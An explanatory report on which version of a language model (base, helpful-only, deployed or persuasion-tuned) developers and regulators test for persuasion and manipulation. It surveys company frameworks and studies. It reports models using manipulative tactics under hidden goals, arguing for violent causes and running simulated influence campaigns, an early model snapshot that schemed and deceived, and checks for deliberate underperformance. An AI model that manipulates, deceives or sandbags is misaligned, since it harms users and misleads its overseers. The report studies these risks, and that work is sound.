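# Which version of a model to test for persuasion and manipulation

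## The versions of a model and what a persuasion test measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change what people believe and do, so several of the companies that build them test new models for persuasion and manipulation before release. A developer first trains a network to predict text, then turns it into an assistant, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and puts filters around it. During this process the developer saves many copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and each copy is called a checkpoint, or version. Each test runs on only one version, and another version of the same model can give the opposite result.

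Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of whether the company's models could plan and run a political influence operation with no human prompting along the way. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, two models completed more than half of the tasks. The first result describes what a member of the public would get by asking, and the second is closer to what the weights can do. The claim that "the model can run an influence campaign" therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the testers used.

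### From text predictor to public assistant

The stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published a checkpoint from each one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) first pretrain the network on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model presumably learns most of what it knows about people at this stage, from text in which they argue, complain, sell things and change their minds. Two shorter phases follow. The first, "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second trains the model to handle long documents.

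The result is the base model. It has only learned to predict text, so when given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions of the same sort. Its training text can nevertheless include examples of an assistant at work. The Olmo team, for instance, deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later stages.

Everything after this point is post-training. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, applies the same next-token objective to prompts paired with good responses, which teaches the model to follow instructions. Preference training takes a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one. (Direct preference optimization, the method in Olmo 3, trains the model directly on these pairs. Conventional reinforcement learning from human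 feedback first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer.) In reasoning training, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and receives a reward when the answer passes a check. For mathematics and code, the check is often a fixed rule. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this rule replaces the learned reward model.

Each of these post-training stages produces its own checkpoint, and together they take much less time than base training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

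Developers do not all follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained models, including Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through reinforcement learning, then preference training, then a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 skips instruction tuning and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. So "the checkpoint after preference training" means different things for different developers. Outsiders can compare stages only where someone has released them, as the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also does for a 16-billion-parameter model. Open weights alone don't guarantee this. For example, Qwen3 32B, a widely used Chinese model, has no public base version.

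Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can mix examples of refusals into the instruction and preference data rather than add them in a separate stage, so a tester who wants an assistant that does not refuse can't always use an earlier checkpoint. The developer may have to train a separate branch, called a helpful-only model, which is post-trained to follow instructions but has had little or no training to refuse harmful ones. Descriptions of how much of this training the model has had vary, even within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, but describes the variant in its influence campaign test as having "reduced harmlessness training". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, similarly refers to "reduced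 safety training". Any remaining reluctance to comply would lower the model's score.

In the last step, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), classifiers that block certain exchanges, and monitoring. The deployed model is the final post-trained model with these additions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different levels of safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. The additions can greatly affect what a test measures. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead, so a test of the public product may partly test a different model.

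"Without safeguards" can therefore mean either that the filters are off or that the refusal training is missing. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it is not a helpful-only model. With the production filters off, it still refused about 90% of malicious requests in a coding test.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, and deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs. This scheme follows *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study. A chatbot that gives a smoker the figures on lung cancer is persuading. If it plays on the smoker's guilt about their children until they stop thinking the matter through, it is manipulating,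 even if every sentence is true. If it invents a diagnosis, it is deceiving. The scheme excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

These distinctions are hard to measure. Philosophers usually define manipulation by intent, and nobody knows how to infer a language model's intent with confidence, so testers look for outward signs instead. Akbulut and colleagues list eight, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Outcomes are also hard to classify, because a ten-point change in belief looks the same on a questionnaire whether evidence or fear caused it. The DeepMind team therefore calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. Most results in this field, including many labelled as manipulation, are about persuasion in the broad sense.

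### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Capability is what a model can do when testers set it up to do its best. This setup is called elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may only show that the testers failed to bring the ability out, or that the model refused or held back. Developers do check for the last two problems. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check, in which a second model graded 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests on that model for signs of refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. The transcripts came from the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained ones.

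Propensity is how often a model does something under given conditions, so a propensity result is incomplete without them. A model that never manipulates on its own initiative may do so readily when a system prompt gives it a hidden goal.

Efficacy is how far a model's messages change people's beliefs or behaviour, and it depends more on the whole encounter than on the weights. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that people who talked with a manipulative chatbot shifted an average of 15.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale. An interface that disclosed the chatbot's tactics on screen during the conversation reduced the average shift to 3.3 points.

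A model can score high on one of these quantities and low on another. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its responses when told to use them, compared with 8.8% when given only a covert goal. The instruction raised the model's propensity to manipulate but often did not make participants more likely to change their minds, so its efficacy mostly stayed the same.

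### The kinds of test

**Belief change in human participants.** People rate a belief, usually from 0 to 100, talk with the model, and rate it again. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that the average size of the shift among 1,035 participants was just under 16 points. A smaller replication with another model gave almost the same figure. This is the only kind of test that measures efficacy directly, and it does so for one version under one prompt. A careful design adds a control group, because people also change their minds when they read ordinary information. The control group in the DeepMind study read static cards. The study also recorded actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

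Ratings taken minutes after a conversation can't show whether the change lasts or which part of the conversation caused it. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tries to address the second problem by collecting ratings throughout the dialogue. The harder limit is ethical, because experiments on real people are often infeasible for the most harmful topics, as Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Those are the topics safety testers care about most. In one cheaper and safer design, one group of people writes the prompts and another judges the resulting messages, but the messages are then not tailored to the people judging them.

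In tests with **simulated conversation partners**, a second language model plays the person. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to get the other to say a keyword. Such tests are cheap, repeatable and harmless. They estimate capability, and they are a proxy for efficacy only to the extent that the simulated person changes its mind the way people do. Ordinary prompted models do this rather badly, scoring 64 on Moore's measure of human-likeness, compared with 80 for a human reference. A purpose-built simulator that updates its belief by Bayesian rules scored 81, so the weakness may lie more in how the person is simulated than in the use of simulation. Most existing tests use ordinary prompted models.

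Kowal and colleagues measure how often a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 topics, from harmless facts to incitement to violence. A simulated user starts out disbelieving a claim (between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale), the model under test is told to persuade the user, and a third model judges whether each message tries to do so. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model when the study came out, argued for joining ISIS.

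This measures one kind of propensity, the willingness to follow an explicit order. A model that passes might still manipulate someone unasked, in pursuit of its own goal, and the researchers say that their direct prompts do not test for that. The reason to count attempts is that a message that fails on one reader may work on another, and a model can send a great many messages.

In **agentic campaign tasks**, the model uses software tools over many steps to run a whole campaign. In Anthropic's version, the model gets simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. It is told to reduce turnout for a candidate or to inflame divisions between groups. The environment bans accounts and limits posting rates to test whether the model adapts. Each campaign is scored out of 32 on a rubric.

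This test measures capability when run on a helpful-only model, and propensity when run on the fully trained model, which refuses. Neither result measures efficacy, because the audience consists of simulated users. Much of the score also reflects planning and logistics, which a model could do well even if its posts were unpersuasive.

**Prediction of human choices.** The last kind of test involves no persuasion. The tester shows a model the transcript of a psychology experiment and measures the probability it gives to what the participant did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this, Psych-201, with nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people. Their score is the average of −log *p* over those responses, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each one. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69 and a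 probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, so lower is better. Pretraining minimises the same quantity on general text.

Such a test measures a model's capability to predict people, which is relevant to persuasion only if it helps the model persuade them. Its practical advantage is that it runs as easily on a base model as on an assistant. The conversational tests are harder to run on a base model because it has not been trained to hold a conversation or pursue a goal that someone gives it.

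### Four candidates

The deployed model is the version people use. A helpful-only model shows what the assistant can do when it doesn't refuse. The base model may have knowledge of people that later training has weakened or hidden. A persuasion-tuned model has had extra training to change people's beliefs or actions. Of the four, it is the closest to what a determined group might build if it had weight access, meaning possession of the weights and so the ability to retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

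Supporters of these four versions disagree partly about whom to worry about: ordinary users, people who get round the safeguards, or whoever might obtain the weights. The rest of their disagreement depends on two factual questions: whether post-training hides what a model knows about people, and whether knowing people better makes a model more persuasive. If both are true, tests on an assistant, even a helpful-only one, could understate what someone could get out of the same weights by retraining them. If either is false, there is much less reason to test the base model separately. There would still be some reason to test the persuasion-tuned model, because training can make a model more persuasive without teaching it anything new about people.

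## What developers and regulators test now

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all tested models for persuasion or manipulation, but they haven't all tested the same version, and the consequences of a bad result would differ between companies. Those consequences depend largely on whether persuasion or manipulation is a tracked risk, meaning one that the company's published safety framework commits it to assess. Google and xAI track manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 until April 2025. Anthropic runs one of the more demanding tests, but its scaling policy of October 2024 set no threshold for persuasion.

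### Google

Google's framework is built around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company published the first version in May 2024 and added a level for harmful manipulation in the third, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 22 September 2025. A model reaches that level only if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow, compared with a world without generative AI. This is a much higher bar than the one in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they can change users' beliefs, something ordinary chatbots already do in experiments.

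Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps this definition word for word and keeps the label "exploratory", because research on severe harm from manipulation is still young. The update also added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for misalignment, but not for manipulation. These levels are meant to catch significant risks before they become severe.

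Google runs early warning evaluations before a new frontier model's first external release. If a model scores above an alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely to decide whether it has reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation study with 610 people, in which Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored well below the alert threshold. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not it had been told to persuade, but this increase did not count against it because Google bases its decision mainly on efficacy rather than propensity. Google gives no number for the alert threshold, so it is hard to judge how large that gap was.

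According to the same report, Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation during development, and the published comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the final version of Gemini 3 Pro. The CBRN tests, misalignment tests and outside evaluations instead used "a similar earlier version", and Google argued that the final model was not materially more capable.

Google does not state whether any of those versions lacked safety training. This matters because the framework defines a critical level as what a model could do "absent mitigation measures" and lists safety fine-tuning as one of the mitigations. Read strictly, the threshold applies to a model without safety training, but the published figure is for a model that presumably had it. The gap may be small in practice. Gemini 3 Pro mostly did what the experimenters asked, so outright refusals probably didn't distort the result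 much. But safety training could also make a model gentler or more balanced when it complies, and testing only the final version can't detect that.

The framework also covers theft. Google counts misuse of "deployed or exfiltrated models" as part of the risk and warns that someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove safeguards trained into them. It still recommends only moderately strong security for a model at the manipulation level, designed with insiders and well-resourced non-state groups in mind. It reasons that harm from manipulation would build up fairly slowly and that society has other ways to defend itself.

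Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) adds a further complication, because Google tested this model for manipulation in Deep Think mode, in which it reasons for longer. The maximum odds ratio on measures of belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. For illustration, if 20% of people changed their minds after reading the flashcards, the odds would be 0.25, and multiplying by 3.6 would give odds of 0.9, or about 47% of people. The typical effect was smaller, since 3.6 was the highest ratio across several measures.

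In Google's cybersecurity tests of the same model, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once the testers accounted for the extra computation, and it showed no sign of greater ability even with a large budget. These results don't support the assumption that the mode with the most reasoning is also the most dangerous. Longer reasoning might affect persuasion differently, but the card gives a manipulation result only for Deep Think. Whether longer reasoning makes this model more or less persuasive could affect which setting should be tested.

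Google's rules for later versions of a model may miss increases in persuasive ability. After a post-training run, the company checks whether general capabilities have materially increased, using measures such as the model's size and its scores on standard benchmarks. It does a full new assessment only if they have and the increase could undermine the case for release. This is sensible for biology or hacking, where dangerous skill tends to rise with general skill, but extra training might make a model more persuasive without raising its scores on coding or reasoning benchmarks. Google may run shorter versions of its early warning tests in such cases, but its framework does not require them.

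Google now publishes more about manipulation than it used to. The Gemini 3 Pro report had about three pages on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen, with separate parts on threat models, elicitation and independent testing. The report also has sections on testing misuse safeguards for cybersecurity and CBRN, but none for manipulation.

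### OpenAI

OpenAI was early to treat persuasion as a serious risk. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked four risk categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each category. For persuasion, "high" meant a model about as effective as someone who could shift opinion across a country, and "critical" meant one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

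The framework called for two ratings, one before mitigations and one after. They had different uses. A high rating before mitigations obliged OpenAI to protect the weights more strongly, since a thief would not be bound by the company's safeguards. The rating after mitigations decided whether OpenAI could release the model, and only a medium rating or lower allowed it. This is a good way to think about the choice of version in general: the unprotected model shows how carefully to guard the weights, and the protected one shows whether the product is fit to release. (The framework also included a commitment to test fine-tuned versions.)

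OpenAI explained in its system cards from this period that the "pre-mitigation" models were research variants post-trained to be helpful and not to refuse, so they were helpful-only models rather than base models. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written output just inside the medium band in August 2024, and later rated o1 and GPT-4.5 medium too. A high rating after mitigations would have blocked release.

In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of the framework that left out persuasion. It had narrowed the framework to severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and judged that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion by banning the use of its products for political manipulation, investigating influence operations and continuing to study how persuasive its models are. It also argued that much of the problem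 needs society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from.

This argument has some merit. A filter on one company's chatbot can't do much about propaganda that people can also produce with other models, and persuasion rarely causes a sudden, countable disaster. But the argument is about how severe and distinct the harm is, not about new evidence that the models had become less persuasive. Measuring severity in deaths and dollars also suits some harms better than others, since the dollar cost of a manipulated election, for example, is hard to estimate.

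The change took effect in the system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI published the day after it released the new framework. The card left out the ratings of persuasion before and after mitigations, which had let outsiders compare two versions of the same model. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' disclosures by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, counts 16 pages on frontier risks in the card, about half its length. Those pages cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

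### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic tests for influence operations, but its scaling policy, which ties stronger safeguards to particular capabilities, has no threshold for persuasion. In the October 2024 version, the company acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments, saying that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. Test results can still inform Anthropic's decisions, but no score automatically obliges it to act, and outsiders have no threshold to hold it to.

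Anthropic is the most thorough of the four in choosing which versions to test. It ran its dangerous-capability tests on four snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, and it runs its influence campaign test on versions with and without full safety training. Few published persuasion tests report results for both kinds of version.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, lists harmful manipulation with CBRN and cybersecurity among the dual-use capabilities that it assesses under its framework, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). An earlier document, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), is clearer than most about the version: the company ran every evaluation in it on a "near-final release checkpoint". This model had already gone through safety training. Refusals could therefore have lowered its scores on dangerous capabilities. The checkpoint was not quite the public product either, because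 in the version for software developers xAI also adds a fixed system prompt about its safety policy and filters on what users send in.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and has no category for persuasion.

| Developer | Is persuasion or manipulation a tracked risk? | Version tested | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, at an exploratory level, since September 2025 | Several during development; the published Gemini 3 Pro result is for the final model | Effect compared with a non-AI baseline, and whether the model reached the alert threshold |
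| OpenAI | From 2023 to April 2025 | While tracked: helpful-only variants and the launched model | While tracked: a risk rating and test scores |
| Anthropic | No threshold in its October 2024 policy, but it tests influence operations | A version with reduced safety training, and the fully trained model | Campaign test results with and without safeguards |
| xAI | Yes | Near-final release checkpoint (Grok 4 Fast) | A section on manipulation in the Grok 4.20 card |

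None of these companies reports a persuasion or manipulation test on a base model. The closest is a remark in the Gemini 3 Pro report that the end of a pretraining run can trigger a round of evaluations. Those are general checks of areas such as coding, reasoning and behaviour, used to show whether a model needs the early warning tests. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework places the equivalent check after a post-training run and does not mention pretraining. One likely reason for the lack of reported base-model tests across the industry is that base models are poorly suited to conversations and campaign tasks.

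### What the EU asks for

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk", and the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists them in a sample company framework based on the Code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and three months later it signed up to assess harmful manipulation, a very similar risk, for European regulators.

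The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Google's slightly different definition centres on what happens to people who interact with the model, so a campaign of thousands of fake accounts, whose audience never knowingly talks to a chatbot, fits the Code's definition better.

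The Code's requirements for elicitation are fairly demanding. Evaluators must try to avoid underestimating the model, and the methods they can use include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computation and extra tools. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are considering. The right test therefore depends on the attacker. Clever prompting is enough to test for misuse by someone with an ordinary account, but it is too weak a test if the realistic attacker has the weights and some money for training.

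The Code also specifies a version, though only in its rules on monitoring models after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as the helpful-only model if one exists. A company that provided only a helpful-only version as the second of these would almost certainly comply, even though a base model arguably has fewer mitigations, having had no safety training. The Code requires the counterpart of a version on the market, and a base model is a much earlier stage of the same model.

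Under the Code, companies set their own risk tiers and report to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company could therefore run a manipulation test under the Code without the public learning which checkpoint it used.

The AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban concerns systems as companies sell them and people use them, so the deployed version is the natural one to test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no category for manipulation.

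### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators often work on an earlier version than the public gets, since they need time to test before release. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave them a "similar earlier version". One group sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Google applies such results to the final model on the grounds that its capabilities had not materially changed. That is a good argument for a test of capability, but this test measured how readily the model produced harmful material, which a few weeks of further post-training can change a lot while leaving its abilities much the same.

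In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later snapshot. Apollo's finding was useful because Anthropic could still act on it, but it would have described the released model poorly.

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer must usually test the public product, unless the developer has released the weights. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compared companies this way, using the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which counts how often a model tries to persuade when told to. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus all tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. In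 a later round, the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. Outsiders can do this work quickly and repeat it for each new release, and developers can't choose the version for them. But when a model refuses, outsiders can't tell how persuasive it could have been. If a new model stops arguing for terrorism, its score improves even if it could still do so persuasively.

Two recent arrangements may give some outside evaluators better access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can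 redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Access like an employee's could plausibly include helpful-only models and unreleased snapshots, which would remove the main obstacle for outside testers.

Whether anyone will use it to study persuasion is less clear. METR is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo for studying scheming, and Goodfire for interpreting what happens inside a network. A persuasion study with hundreds of participants is a different kind of project because it requires ethics review and recruitment. For now, developers and academic researchers do most of that work.

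## The case for testing the deployed model

Most people who use a chatbot only use the deployed model, so that is the version whose replies could harm them, for example by frightening someone out of taking a medicine. People who favour testing it therefore want to know how often it tries to manipulate users, how it behaves when nobody has given it a hidden goal, and how well its safeguards hold. On this view, a model that could talk people out of their savings but never tries to is safer to release than a less skilled one that often does.

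Very roughly, the expected harm is the number of conversations, times the share in which the model attempts manipulation, times the average harm per attempt. A capability test helps estimate only the last term, and that term also depends partly on the deployed system, because safety training and filters change the message that reaches the user.

### What a finished model does with a hidden goal

In a Google DeepMind study, for example, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India). About a third of the participants read static cards that favoured one side of a question. The others chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which was also given a side to argue. Under "explicit steering", the researchers used the system prompt to instruct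 Gemini to pursue a covert goal using particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the covert goal without instructing it to manipulate, and they instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

Both conditions put a hidden aim in the system prompt, so they are closer to what a dishonest business could do with a chatbot built on Google's model than to default behaviour. The study's closest test of default behaviour is a set of simulated conversations in which Gemini's only task was to help the person decide. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of its responses in those conversations.

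Participants rated their beliefs and also made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, which covered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the American finance study, they split a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a $1 bonus on their split. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional.

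The researchers counted a belief as "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of the 0–100 scale to the side the model or cards argued for. They counted it as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance. The table gives odds ratios against the cards, so 1 means Gemini did no better than a few paragraphs of slanted text. Each cell gives the figure for explicit steering first, then non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

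| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle (petition, or asking for advice) | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The finance results stand out. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted fund, 49% strengthened that preference after explicit steering and 42% after non-explicit steering, compared with 17% after reading the cards. The effect on money was smaller, with 62% and 60% staking their bonus, compared with 52% after the cards. In the health studies, Gemini was only slightly more effective than the cards, and with only a covert goal it was less effective at strengthening beliefs.

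Akbulut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak health results. The health cards, which took the form of reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. Gemini's safeguards on health topics may also have made it stick closely to its script, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on those topics. If the safeguards were responsible, testing a version without them would have overstated the risk to ordinary users, and the health figures understate what the model can do without them.

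Results also varied by country. Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK or US to commit themselves or their money on policy and health questions, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A developer that tests only on Americans will learn little about how its model affects users in other countries.

### Why counting tactics does not measure persuasive power

The 30.3% and 8.8% rates of manipulative responses come from the public policy studies, where a second language model checked every reply. None of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions.

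One reason may be that some tactics were linked to more persuasion and others to less, so a total across them would predict little. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, though, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini could also have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

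Another reason is that much of the persuasive effect comes from plain information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders and found that the number of checkable factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact across 13 groups of conversations. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A model that recites statistics, true or false, can therefore be very persuasive while scoring close to zero on DeepMind's list of tactics.

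The count of tactics is also rough. DeepMind's automated judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. DeepMind also counted tactics only for public policy. In finance and health, explicit steering produced significantly more belief change than non-explicit steering on three of eight outcomes, so the finding that manipulative tactics add nothing may not extend beyond policy questions.

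This makes it risky to infer capability from behaviour. A deployed model may be very persuasive even if it rarely manipulates, or may manipulate constantly but be bad at it. Defenders of deployed-model testing can accept this, because they don't need the tactic count to measure capability. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself ("process harm"), whether or not it succeeds.

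A harder problem for defenders is that a model's propensity to manipulate in one setting may be a poor guide to its propensity in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debating, selling a product and sitting on a hiring committee. For each of five tasks, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the prompt permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales. Each correlation is noisy with only six models, but an average this close to zero doesn't support giving each model a single "manipulativeness" score.

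Simulated users also distort the results. Gemini gave manipulative responses about twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. The rates with simulated participants were 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. A good test of the deployed model would therefore have to cover many kinds of use, preferably with real people, which makes it more expensive than it first appears.

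### Safeguards can change while capability does not

King (2026) explains in Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that the study did not cover safeguards on dangerous subjects such as terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately. Outsiders can test those safeguards with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which counts attempts rather than successes. Kowal and colleagues devote 100 of its topics to the most harmful kinds of persuasion, covering physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, child sexual abuse and torture. The judge model agreed with human labellers on 84% of a sample of messages.

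In FAR.AI's 2025 test, every model argued for all the harmless claims. On the most harmful topics, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so on 59 of 100 topics. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help commit the same acts, it refused all 100 times. Safety training had apparently taught it to recognise a request for help with a crime but not a request to talk someone else into one. A capability test would not have found this gap, which developers could close. According to FAR.AI's post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, attempts fell sharply in newer versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after the group told the companies about the results.

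The improvement at Google did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI's update of February 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those about mass murder and child abuse, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was still 75% after the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with less than 10% of requests on the most harmful topics. Both had also begun to refuse 15–20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for undermining human control of AI, which earlier models almost never refused.

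Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how long the model reasoned, falling from about 90% with brief reasoning to about 25% with long reasoning. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in willingness can't come from what the model had learned. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. Refusing harmful requests doesn't seem to make a model less persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, was consistently the most persuasive model in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which mostly concerned ordinary policy questions.

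Results for successive versions of Gemini Pro rose and fell over a year with no clear trend. Supporters of deployed-model testing see this volatility as a reason to test every release at every available setting. A developer that tested one version for capability and assumed the safeguards would carry over to the next could easily have missed that they had weakened again.

FAR.AI's researchers also question how Google interpreted its efficacy results. In the 610-person study, Gemini 3 Pro's odds of flipping a belief were more than double those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the error bars were too wide for the difference to be significant. The researchers think the newer model is probably more persuasive as well as more willing to persuade. The result is weak evidence that persuasiveness increased and no evidence that it stayed the same. A release test needs enough participants to detect a doubling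 of the odds.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

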